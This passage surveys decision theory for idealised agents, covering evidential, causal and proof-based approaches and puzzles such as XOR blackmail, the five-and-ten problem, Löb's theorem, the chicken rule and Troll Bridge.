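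An agent who intervenes must therefore decide whether to cut the incoming links to the fact she is setting and, separately, whether to keep what she knows about downstream facts. She then conditions on the output she is considering.

| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Option 1: does not pay the driver | Option 2: pays the driver, keeps the $10 |
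| Leave incoming links | Option 3 (ordinary EDT): does not pay the driver | Option 4: pays the driver, burns the $10 |

The traveller pays only if she forgets that she is in town, unless she has committed herself in advance. This leaves options 2 and 4, which differ over a case that Hebbar calls logical XOR blackmail. An agent finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of her death. If she cuts the incoming links, burning it does not affect whether she dies, so she keeps it. If she leaves them in place, burning it is evidence that she will not die soon, so she burns it. Hebbar doubts that an agent could find such a proof and is unsure which option is better. Option 4, which cuts no links, is a form of evidential reasoning in which the agent first sets aside some of what she knows.

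To draw the graph, Hebbar looks at which logical facts are independent of one another given others, much as statisticians do with ordinary causes. This works only if the agent is uncertain about the facts. Once she knows them all, every probability is 0 or 1 and no pattern of dependence remains. She might restore an earlier state of her beliefs, or use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time, and consult its estimates from before it reached the answer. A third suggestion, which needs no artificial ignorance, is to count two facts as related when their shortest proofs, or the shortest informal arguments for them, share structure. Hebbar's procedure still begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent then checks and revises. A proper formalisation would have to remove the need for that guess.

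Hebbar's agent also never updates her probabilities on observations, because otherwise she would count her copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a subject once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she remembers no earlier waking. If she gives tails more weight because it leads to more wakings, she puts the odds on tails at 2 to 1. If she then reasons that her decision to bet takes effect twice if the coin landed tails, she doubles the odds again and bets at 4 to 1, although the break-even odds are 2 to 1.

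In ordinary counterfactual mugging, an agent who does not update still gives the coin even odds, so she pays. The result changes if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some remote digit of π is even, and the agent has worked out the digit. The digit is not downstream of her choice, so she still knows it after forgetting downstream facts. Hebbar concludes that she will refuse to pay unless she has separately committed to being updateless about mathematics.

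## Evidential decision theory as a theory without interventions

An evidential agent facing her twin uses ordinary conditional probability to work out what to expect once she learns that she has cooperated. She does not ask what would happen if their shared program returned something else. EDT is the oldest proposal that does without interventions. Richard Jeffrey gave it its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, before causal decision theory existed, and Arif Ahmed is its best-known recent defender.

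### Why a copy needs no special treatment

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, formulate EDT and CDT to isolate the difference between them. They divide each state into upstream facts K, which the act does not influence, and downstream facts C, which it does.

EDT(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) · Σ_C P(C | K, a) · u(K, C, a)

CDT(a) = Σ_K P(K) · Σ_C P(C | K, a) · u(K, C, a)

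The two lines differ only in the first probability. In the evidential line, the two probabilities multiply to P(K, C | a), so an evidential agent gets the same answer wherever she draws the boundary between upstream and downstream. A causal agent has to draw it correctly, because she must not condition the upstream probabilities on her act.

A copy's act is causally upstream of the agent's own, so intervening on the agent's act does not change it. FDT handles this with a graph of logical dependence, which requires judging whether the copy computes the same function. EDT needs only a correlation between the two acts. Suppose an imperfect copy matches the agent nine times in ten. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and that of defecting is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent therefore cooperates without having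 to decide whether the copy runs her algorithm.

However, the correlation matters only if it still holds given everything she already knows. If MacAskill's predictor bases its prediction only on whether the agent is Scottish or English, and she knows which she is, she already knows what the prediction was. Her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she takes both boxes.

### The tickle defence

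Ellery Eells used this point to defend EDT in the early 1980s. The smoking lesion works through a desire to smoke, and a person can notice that desire (the "tickle") before she acts on it. Suppose that 95% of people who feel the craving have the lesion, and that the lesion influences smoking only through the craving. An agent who feels the craving has a 5.9% chance of escaping cancer, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth $60,000 to her and abstaining $59,000, so EDT now recommends smoking, as CDT does.

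Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes this as conditioning on a confounder, a variable that produces a correlation between two things without either causing the other. On this view, the evidential theorist is imitating causal reasoning. She can reply that she conditions on everything she knows, including the craving, and did not select the craving for its causal role.

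The defence works only if the agent can detect whatever carries the correlation. It fails if a lesion alters her choice without producing a feeling, or if the agent has little insight into its own workings. The defence may also extend to Newcomb's problem, which would be a drawback for anyone who adopted EDT to get the million. Eells thought that the predictor relies on the agent's beliefs and desires, which she can also detect, and that EDT therefore recommends two-boxing. But if the predictor simulates the agent's whole deliberation, the prediction tracks her final choice as well as her initial desires, and introspection need not remove the correlation.

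Jeffrey tried a related repair, *ratifiability*, which requires an agent to choose only an act that still looks best assuming she has decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, if she assumes she has decided to take one box, the opaque box is probably full, but she would get $1,000 more by actually taking both. Taking both is also $1,000 better if she assumes she has decided to do that, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of such requirements, partly because in some problems no act meets them.

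### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, constructed a case to which Eells's defence does not apply. Its later and better-known form is called XOR blackmail, where "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". A perfectly reliable and honest predictor sends the owner of a building a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the building has termites, which will cost $1,000,000, or the owner will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter. She did not put the termites there.

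Suppose the letter arrives. If the owner pays, there are no termites, and if he refuses, there are.

Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: −$1,000,000

An evidential agent pays, and the predictor need not be perfect for this to happen. For example, if termites infest 1% of buildings and the predictor errs 1% of the time, an owner who receives the letter and refuses to pay has a 50% chance of having termites, while one who pays has a chance of about one in ten thousand.

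Yet paying does nothing about termites. An owner disposed to pay gets the letter whenever his building is sound, while one disposed to refuse gets it whenever his building is infested. With a perfect predictor and a 1% risk, their expected losses before any letter arrives are:

Disposed to pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Disposed to refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the difference is far larger. A trading program has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a corporate scandal, and a researcher who has read its source code asks for $100 million on the same terms. An evidential program loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

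Causal and functional agents refuse to pay, because whether there are termites depends on neither the act nor the decision function. Noticing his inclination to pay does not stop the evidential agent from paying, because given the letter, what he actually does is still evidence about the termites.

Readers who distrust the infallible predictor in this case may prefer one from Isaacs and Levinstein, in which the agent needs to predict only himself. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John now sees red and doesn't know which round it is, but he is certain that he makes the same decision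 every time he sees red.

If John refuses, the probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, it is about 87%, because payers see extra red lights that carry no information, and each red light is therefore weaker evidence of tails. If torture is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, EDT values that drop at roughly $33,000 and tells him to pay. (These figures come from a version in which the lights also vary in brightness, so that John never has the same experience twice. Without that change, one minority view about self-locating evidence would make the two probabilities equal.)

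In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, captors torture payers exactly as often as refusers. EDT's defenders ask two-boxers in Newcomb's problem why they aren't rich, but here the same question counts against EDT. The case therefore seems a purer example than Newcomb's problem of what Lewis criticized as "managing the news".

An evidential agent can handle both cases by evaluating policies from the perspective she had before the observation. A policy of paying is no evidence about termites or the coin, so an updateless evidential agent keeps her money in both. This does not resolve the smoking lesion, because if the lesion influences which policy people adopt, the policy is also evidence of the lesion.

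### When the agent knows what it will do

EDT assigns no value to an act of probability zero, so a program that works out from its own source code that it will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking only one. Soares and Fallenstein note that this is normal in a deterministic world, where an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every act the agent does not take.

The agent could ignore acts whose value is undefined, but it would then do whatever it was certain of doing. For example, a program certain that it will burn its savings would have only that act to evaluate, so it would burn them. Wolfgang Spohn observed in 1977 that extreme expectations about itself can make an evidential agent do anything.

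Evidential decision theory can also go wrong when an act has a very small probability. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the acts are picking up $1 and picking up $100, and the agent would pay $1,000 to be reset after such damage. Given that it picks up the $100, it is damaged, so it values that act at −$900 and picks up the $1, as it expected to. The conditional probabilities are correct, but they describe what would explain the act, and the agent should not choose on that basis.

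Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent cannot assign probabilities to her options while she is still choosing among them. Spohn defended a similar principle. One argument for it is that if someone offers Ana odds on whether she will take her umbrella, she can accept the bet and then make sure she wins, so her willingness to bet does not measure any prior belief. Alan Hájek replied in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016) that it is rational to have such probabilities. Bets on one's own acts may be a poor way to measure them, and an undecided diner can sensibly think that she will probably order the fish.

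Levi's principle prevents the self-fulfilling certainties, but EDT can then no longer define probabilities conditional on an act as ratios of unconditional probabilities. The principle also limits the probabilities an agent can assign to other people's acts. If she is certain that her twin will act as she does, she cannot assign a probability to the twin's cooperation without assigning one to her own.

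**Random exploration.** An agent can occasionally act at random, so that no act has probability zero and the formula is defined for every act. But the resulting values depend on what is true during the random acts. Suppose a predictor can foresee the agent's habits but not its random choices. A habitual two-boxer who occasionally one-boxes at random always finds the box empty, so one-boxing looks worth nothing. A habitual one-boxer who occasionally takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better. Exploration therefore leads both agents to two-box and end up with $1,000. A reasoner could explore early in its calculations, before a predictor has modelled it, but at later stages it again knows which acts it will not take.

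Hájek argued in 2003 that conditional probability is basic, rather than defined as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. If a point is chosen at random on the surface of a sphere, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero. Yet given that it does, the probability that it is in the western half is clearly one half. Similarly, an agent might have probabilities conditional on an act that she is certain not to perform.

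This seems the best of the three remedies in principle, since it removes the undefined values without adding noise. But the axioms allow almost any value. An agent certain that she will one-box may coherently think the opaque box is 1% likely to be full given two-boxing, or 99% likely. Symmetry determines the value in the sphere example, but something else has to determine it for an act that a known program doesn't take. An agent would need much the same information to evaluate FDT's impossible suppositions.

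### Separating the part that predicts from the part that decides

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) keeps the usual ratio definition of conditional probability by denying that an agent is ever quite certain of its act. Hoang divides an agent into an epistemic system, Emma, and a decision-making system, Dan. Emma assigns probabilities and compares the expected rewards given each of Dan's possible acts, while Dan computes the act. Even if Emma has inspected Dan carefully, he may change slightly before he runs, so she gives each act a probability above zero.

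This division leads to an impossibility result. Dan must choose one of n boxes. Emma is sure that a predictor knows her probabilities and has put the only reward in the first box that she thinks Dan will choose with probability at most 1/n. At least one box must satisfy that condition. Emma therefore knows which box has the reward, yet with ten boxes she thinks Dan will choose a different one with probability at least 90%. Hoang concludes that maximizing conditional expectation is a property a decision may or may not have, and that no algorithm can guarantee it.

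Hoang also derives an exact condition for one-boxing. The predictor starts from the same prior as Emma, has all of her data and more, and assigns probability ω to Dan taking one box. It then fills the opaque box with probability ω. Let p be Emma's probability that Dan takes one box, σ² her variance for ω, R the large prize and r the small one.

P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

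The two probabilities differ by σ²/(p(1 − p)). Emma therefore prefers one-boxing exactly when r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)), that is, when the gain in the chance of the large prize is worth at least as much as the small prize. If p is one half and she expects ω to be either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the box is 82% likely to be full given one-boxing and 18% given two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. If the predictor has no data beyond hers, σ² is zero and she prefers two boxes.

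So an evidential agent's choice depends on how much better the predictor knows Dan than Emma does. Hoang's separation explains where the uncertainty comes from when the agent is a person or a large institution. It is less convincing for a short program that can prove what it will return. Such a program might still malfunction, but the cosmic-ray example suggests that the agent shouldn't be reasoning about that chance.

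### Leaving a system alone

Vassend argues in *Ergo* that EDT also fails at an ordinary inference that involves no predictors. In the example, a computer works most of the time and its owner knows nothing about repairs. Leaving it alone will not change how likely it is to work, and tinkering will make it less likely to work. The owner concludes, without needing exact probabilities, that she should leave it alone.

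On the natural evidential reading, the first premise means that P(works | leave alone) equals P(works), and the second means that P(works | tinker) is lower than P(works). These premises contradict each other. P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each act is, so if one is below P(works), the other must be above it. For example, suppose the computer gets through two weeks in three without a fault when nobody touches it, and one in three after tinkering. If there is a 10% chance that she tinkers, P(works) is 63%, which is lower than the 67% for P(works | leave alone).

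Vassend stresses that the agent need not have beliefs about her own acts. Her probabilities only have to be consistent with some distribution over them. Someone who gives herself a 20% chance of passing an exam if she studies, and 20% if she doesn't, cannot reasonably be 90% confident of passing. CDT avoids the contradiction by using one distribution for the undisturbed computer and another for the computer after an intervention.

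The proof has a gap, though, because it assumes that the probability of tinkering is above zero. If the only consistent distribution makes it certain that she does not tinker with the computer, both premises can be true if we take conditional probability as basic, as Vassend does for this argument.

An evidential theorist can also give up the first premise. Leaving the computer alone still has the highest conditional probability of success, so EDT recommends the right act. Vassend objects that her prior belief about the computer would then depend on her beliefs about what she will do, and she could no longer base it on the computer's record. But the record comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so it seems natural to use it to set P(works | leave alone) instead. Vassend's point about where conditional probabilities come from holds up better. If an evidential agent may take them freely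 from causal models, she can reach any verdict a causal theorist would, and the two theories no longer disagree.

### Bets on the past and the laws

Ahmed has made a similar objection to causal decision theory, using cases in which causal agents seem to bet badly. In one case, an agent is certain that determinism is true and that she cannot influence the past or the laws of nature. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either act places a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together require her to keep it down.

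| | Past and laws require her to keep it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Let p be her probability for the left-hand column. A causal agent holds p fixed whether or not she raises her arm, so raising it has an expected value of $11p − $1 and keeping it down has an expected value of $11p − $10. She therefore raises it. But under determinism, raising it means that the past did not require her to keep it down, so she is certain to lose $1. An evidential agent keeps her arm down and is certain to win $1.

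In a second case, the agent is confident that a deterministic theory L states the true laws. She can assert L or deny it, and cares only about speaking the truth. On the standard account of counterfactuals, if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same and a small violation of the actual laws would have led to the different act. If L is true and she asserts it, then had she denied it, L would have been false and her denial true. If L is true and she denies it, then had she asserted it, L would have been false and so would her assertion. Asserting L therefore never looks better to her than denying it, even though it seems the obvious choice.

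Causal theorists can instead use counterfactuals that hold the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, agrees that this gives the right answer in both bets, but changes the first so that the agent bets on whether the true laws, whatever they are, and yesterday's actual state together require her to keep her arm down. The causal agent again holds the wrong thing fixed and raises her arm.

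Others defend the causal verdict or amend the theory less drastically. James Joyce argues that if the past and the laws allow only one act, the agent has no real choice, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that they allow both. Kment replies with another bet. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. An agent who is very confident of determinism should surely bet on it, but Joyce's reasoning appears to imply that she should bet against it.

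Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson suggest ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain would violate the laws, given the act. The agent then ignores the prospect of raising her arm and winning $10. Kment avoids this by adding a coin that landed heads yesterday with probability 0.4. Raising her arm now wins $1 if the past required her to keep it down or if the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if the past required that and the coin landed tails. Either act can lawfully lead to winning or losing, so the amendment excludes neither outcome and she raises her arm, even though raising it wins 40% of the time and keeping it down wins 60%.

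In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco answers a related dilemma of Adam Elga's by treating the laws as predictors. Her defence relies on the fact that a causal agent's valuations can change with what the agent expects to do.

### Kment's mixed rule

Kment argues that causal agents go wrong by supposing away facts they should hold fixed. A fact is *unaffected* if the decision has no causal influence on it. The past and the laws are unaffected, and Kment holds that an agent should never suppose away a fact she is certain is unaffected. When a causal agent imagines raising her arm and winning, she supposes away the connection between the past, the laws and her act.

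Kment's rule evaluates each act on the assumption that it is *open*, meaning compatible with all the unaffected facts. Let O be the claim that act a is open, and D the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent performs a.

U(a) = P(D | O) · EDT(a, given D) + P(not D | O) · CDT(a, given not D)

The agent reasons evidentially on the assumption that her act is settled by facts it doesn't affect, and causally on the assumption that it isn't, then averages the two results. In Ahmed's first case she is certain of D, so she keeps her arm down.

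Kment's rule does not always agree with EDT about asserting L. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L is true and the past requires her to deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and the past requires her to assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and both acts are open. Her act gives her no evidence about L, so under EDT she should assert it, with a 70% chance of being right. Under Kment's rule, she first assumes that asserting L is open, which eliminates the 60% possibility and leaves L only 25% likely. She then assumes that denying L is open, which eliminates only the 10% possibility and leaves a one-third chance that the denial is true. She therefore denies L, even though she thinks it is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, though it is at least as surprising as the verdicts that motivated the rule.

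In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that unaffected facts settle her act values the options as an evidential agent does and takes one box. If she is certain that they do not, and gives the opaque box an even chance of being full, one-boxing is worth $500,000 to her and two-boxing $501,000. Kment accepts that the dominance argument for two boxes is therefore not always valid, and notes that raising one's arm dominates in Ahmed's case too. If the agent is unsure whether unaffected facts settle her act, and thinks both acts equally likely under determinism, a probability of about 0.2% that they do is enough to make one-boxing better.

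This produces an awkward jump in the values of the acts. Suppose she is certain that the past fixes a 99% chance of one act or the other, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The values stay at $500,000 and $501,000, and change to $990,000 and $11,000 only when she becomes certain that the past fully determines her act. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities jump as well. While both acts are open, she learns nothing by assuming that one of them is open. Once she is certain of determinism, assuming that an act is open amounts to assuming that she performs it. This explains the jump, but it may not satisfy anyone who doubted that so small a difference should matter.

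For a deterministic program that knows it is one, Kment's rule is the same as EDT. Such a program cooperates with its twin, but it also pays in XOR blackmail, because the past settles both whether there are termites and how the program responds to the letter. If the program is certain that it will not perform an act, it gives probability zero to the act being open to it, so the rule does not assign the act a value.

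## Choosing by what each act logically implies

A material conditional, unlike a ratio of probabilities, applies even to an act that the agent is sure it will not perform, although the conditional is then trivially true. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that this triviality is harmless as long as the agent is still undecided. Material conditionals are appealing partly because they are simple, requiring only elementary logic and no ranking of worlds by similarity.

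### Bob and the two taps

In this model, a possible world consists of an environment (the relevant external facts), an act and an outcome. A fixed function gives the outcome for every pair of environment and act, and it contains all the causal information in the model. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world he considers possible.

Bob is in a hotel bathroom in Italy and wants a hot shower. The left tap has no label. The right one has a "c", which he takes to mean "cold", but it stands for *caldo*, or "hot".

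| World | Left tap | Right tap | Bob turns on | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | cold | hot | left | cold |
| β | hot | cold | left | hot |
| γ | hot | cold | right | cold |
| δ | cold | hot | right | hot |

Bob considers only β and γ possible. "If I turn on the left tap, I will get hot water" is false only in α, so he believes it. "If I turn on the right tap, I will get cold water" is false only in δ, so he believes that too. He rationally turns on the left tap, but gets cold water because he is wrong about the plumbing.

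"If I turn on the left tap, I will get *cold* water" is trivially true in γ, where Bob turns on the right tap. He avoids the mistake of believing it because he also considers β possible, where he turns on the left tap and the sentence is false. Bonanno's assumption A1 requires that, for each available act, the agent considers some world possible in which he performs it.

The defence of A1 is Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction. This view applies only to the choice at hand. A person can be sure that she will not jump out of the window tomorrow, because she can treat tomorrow's decision as a different agent's. The view also implies that an agent who is still deliberating cannot know that she will choose rationally, because knowing this would usually tell her what she will do.

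Once Bob has decided on the left tap, he no longer considers γ possible, so every material conditional about the right tap becomes trivially true for him. If he now says "if I were to turn on the right tap, I would get cold water", Bonanno interprets this as a restatement of what Bob believed before he decided. Bonanno interprets "if I had turned on the right tap", said afterwards, in the same way, provided that the outcome did not surprise Bob.

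### What the agent may infer from his own choice

The model's second assumption, independence, is that the agent must consider the same environments possible whichever act he performs, and give them the same probabilities. Outcomes can still depend on the act. For example, if he thinks there is a 70% chance that he has a gene that makes smoking cause cancer, he can expect a 70% chance of cancer if he smokes and none if he doesn't. But he cannot believe that the opaque box is full if he takes one box and empty if he takes both, or that his twin will do whatever he does. He therefore has the same expected utilities as a causal agent, so he two-boxes, defects against his twin and smokes despite the lesion.

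Bonanno supports this assumption with an example adapted from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he firmly believes that he is not one. Suppose that 10% of people are psychopaths. A friend tells him that, in a study, every psychopath firmly believed that he was not one, but only 10% of other people were so sure. If Paul counts his own belief as evidence, his probability of being a psychopath becomes

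0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%

and he decides not to press. The friend adds that all the psychopaths in the study chose to press a fake button. If Paul counts his new decision as evidence too, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, and decides to press after all. Bonanno takes this circle as a strong sign that an agent should not treat his own beliefs or acts as evidence, though he should take account of the 10% base rate.

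An evidential agent would not keep changing his mind, as Paul does. He evaluates pressing on the supposition that he presses, which makes it at least 53% likely that he is a psychopath, so he doesn't press the button. Paul changes his mind because he evaluates pressing using evidence that he would have only if he didn't press.

If utilities can vary with the environment, the model can include a gene that makes people want to smoke. An agent might then learn something about his genes from how much he wants to smoke, as in the tickle defence, but Bonanno leaves that question for later work.

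### Counterfactual nonrealism

If "I would have got cold water" only restates an earlier belief, perhaps counterfactuals are about nothing more than such beliefs. Jessica Taylor described a view of this kind in 2020 and called it *counterfactual nonrealism*. On this view, there are only the acts the agent takes and the observations it makes, and no fact about what an untaken act would have led to. While choosing, the agent does not know what it will do, so several acts are possible from its perspective, and it can ask which consequences follow from each. Later it may work out from its source code that it could only have done what it did, and all its conditionals about other acts then become trivially true.

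This makes it difficult to judge another agent's choice. In one of Bonanno's examples, Pete can quit a card game and keep $1,000, or play and either double it or lose everything. He holds a 1 and his opponent holds a 2, so he quits. Zack, who has seen only the opponent's card, trusts Pete not to play a losing hand and therefore believes "if Pete plays, he will win". Jack has seen both cards and believes "if Pete plays, he will lose". Since Pete does not play, both conditionals are true. A nonrealist can appeal to the fact that Jack is better informed. But an observer informed enough to predict Pete's choice would accept both conditionals, and could not use them to decide whether he was right to quit.

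Taylor came to prefer an alternative on which an agent considering a different act supposes that it has different source code. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski thinks that nonrealism as she describes it combines two separate claims. The first is that counterfactuals are subjective, and the second is that an agent should assess an act by adding it to what it already knows and seeing what follows. One can accept the first claim without the second, and it is the second that causes the trouble described below.

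### Searching for proofs

*Proof-based updateless decision theory* is an algorithm that chooses policies using material conditionals. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent has a description of its own program and of a second program that computes what happens in the world. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each policy in turn for a proof of "if my program returns this policy, this outcome occurs", and it adopts the first policy for which there is one. In effect, it picks the policy for which it can prove the highest minimum utility. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do.

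In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the world program runs the agent's program twice, so there is a proof that returning "cooperate" earns $1,000,000. If PA is consistent, there is no proof that either act earns $1,001,000, so the agent cooperates. Unlike an FDT agent, this agent needs no graph of logical dependence, because a proof about the outcome must cover every copy of its program, in whatever form the world program contains it.

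The algorithm is more a definition of a good choice than a practical method, since no ordinary program can always determine whether a proof exists. It also performs badly in a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev. A person and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The person expects the agent to predict him perfectly, so he writes 9. The agent does predict this, and proves that its best choice is to write 1.

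### The five-and-ten problem

A more basic difficulty arises when there is a proof of what a program will do. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "low", in a world that pays $1 for "low", $2 for "medium" and $3 for "high". There is a proof that the program does not return "medium", so there is also a proof that if it returns "medium", it gets $3. If the algorithm evaluates this program's options, it may conclude that "medium" is best.

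In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent makes a similar mistake about itself. There is a $5 note and a $10 note on a table, and it may take one. It knows its own program, which searches all proofs up to some very great length for a proof of a statement of this form, with x greater than y:

If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y.

The agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that doing so is better, and otherwise takes the $10, so the rule looks safe.

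The problem depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that PA can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can also prove S itself. So proving that conditional is enough to establish that S has a proof.

The argument for this is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. A machine can check proofs, so there is also a proof that L has a proof. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of S. We are assuming that S is true if it has a proof, so S is true. This reasoning derives S from "L has a proof", so it proves L. L therefore has a proof, and so S has one too.

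Now let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose S has a proof that the search can reach.
2. The agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for, since 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, like every other material conditional about taking the $10.
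5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. This argument uses only logic and the two programs, so it can itself be written out as a proof.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has not made a logical error. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the agent takes the $5. The agent did not begin with any expectation about its choice, since the proof that made it take the $5 also established that it would. Löb's original theorem allows proofs of any length, but a search must limit proof length if it is to end. Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. This version also helps programs that read each other's code to cooperate.

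### The chicken rule

The usual remedy is the *chicken rule*. Before it considers consequences, the agent looks for a proof that it will not perform some act. If it finds one, it immediately performs that act. With two options, the agent therefore does the opposite of whatever it proves it will do.

Suppose again that S has a proof. The world program pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get $10" is also provable. The agent cannot get both $10 and nothing, so the two proofs show that it does not take the $10. Under the chicken rule, it therefore takes the $10, which makes S false. Step 5 fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

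If PA is consistent, the agent never acts on the rule. If it found a proof that it would not perform some act, it would perform that act. PA can prove whatever a program actually returns, so it would also prove that the agent performs the act, which is a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has the same protection when it evaluates itself, because it starts with the best outcome. If it could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, and would adopt it.

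Like A1 for Bob, the chicken rule therefore prevents a program from ruling out any of its acts. The rule covers only proofs in PA, so someone who reads the program and also assumes that PA is consistent can work out that the agent takes the $10.

### The happy dance problem

Material conditionals can mislead an agent even when it is uncertain what it will do. Demski describes such a case in *The Happy Dance Problem*, based mainly on researcher Scott Garrabrant's ideas. An agent may receive a pile of money. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, which it would find embarrassing.

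| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money and dance | 0.4 | $900 |

The agent is updateless, so it has to compare the policies of dancing and not dancing. Suppose it represents the policy of dancing by the material conditional "if I get the money, I dance", and conditions on that. It then discards only the case in which it gets the money and does not dance, and scales up the probabilities of the other cases. It treats the policy of not dancing in the same way.

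Dance: (0.4 / 0.9) × $900 = $400

Do not dance: (0.1 / 0.6) × $1,000 ≈ $167

The agent prefers to dance, although dancing costs it $100 and doesn't affect whether the money arrives. It expected to dance, so conditioning on not dancing eliminates most of the cases where it gets the money.

One might object that a good reasoner would not have expected to dance in the first place. Demski replies that an agent certain that it will dance if it gets the money does no better. If that agent conditions on the policy of not dancing, the only case left is the one without money, which is worth nothing. So it dances, as it expected, much as the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5.

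In *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant had proposed a different way to suppose that an agent follows a policy. The agent sets its probability of dancing, given the money, to one or zero, and leaves the probability of the money at one half. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing $500, so the agent correctly prefers not to dance. But the method fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent's policy should affect the probability that it sees a million dollars. The method does not change that probability, so the agent takes both boxes.

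Demski instead gives the agent beliefs about what its program would return for each input, including inputs it never receives. These outputs are independent of the money in the happy dance problem and correlated with it in transparent Newcomb, so the agent gets both problems right. He concedes that it is unclear where the agent's beliefs about such correlations should come from. Taylor proposes that the agent first update on having received the money. It can then compare $900 with $1,000, but an agent that always updates first will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

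### Troll Bridge

Demski's other case challenges the chicken rule and proof-based reasoning in general. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and having the bridge blown up is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the logical version, the troll does this exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs about each act's utility and chooses the act with the highest utility it can prove.

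Let S now be "if I cross, I get −10". Suppose that S has a proof and the agent still crosses. Its program must then have also found a proof that crossing has some better result. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent does not cross, but it does cross, and PA can prove that too. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. This establishes that if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof, and the agent does not cross.

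Staying is understandable, because the agent cannot prove that PA is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Demski is troubled that the agent becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion, as if walking across a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Sam Eisenstat, who discovered the problem, traces it to reasoning backward from an effect to its cause. The argument begins with the act, infers that a proof search must have produced it, and draws conclusions about PA from that. The logic is valid, but it resembles the neighbour's inference from Ana's umbrella to a weather front. A causal agent would cut that link, but Eisenstat thinks nobody yet has a good equivalent for logical facts. Limiting the length of proofs does not help. In Eisenstat's version, the proof that the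 risky act turns out badly is short, and any proof that it turns out well must be longer than the agent's search allows. The case is therefore also evidence against Garrabrant's conjecture that the conditional with the much shorter proof describes an act's real consequence.

In Troll Bridge, the obstacle from Löb's theorem remains even for agents who reason probabilistically. It does not apply to such agents in a related problem, where agents must prove that their actions will meet certain criteria, an observation that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit to Stuart Armstrong in *Understanding Trust*.

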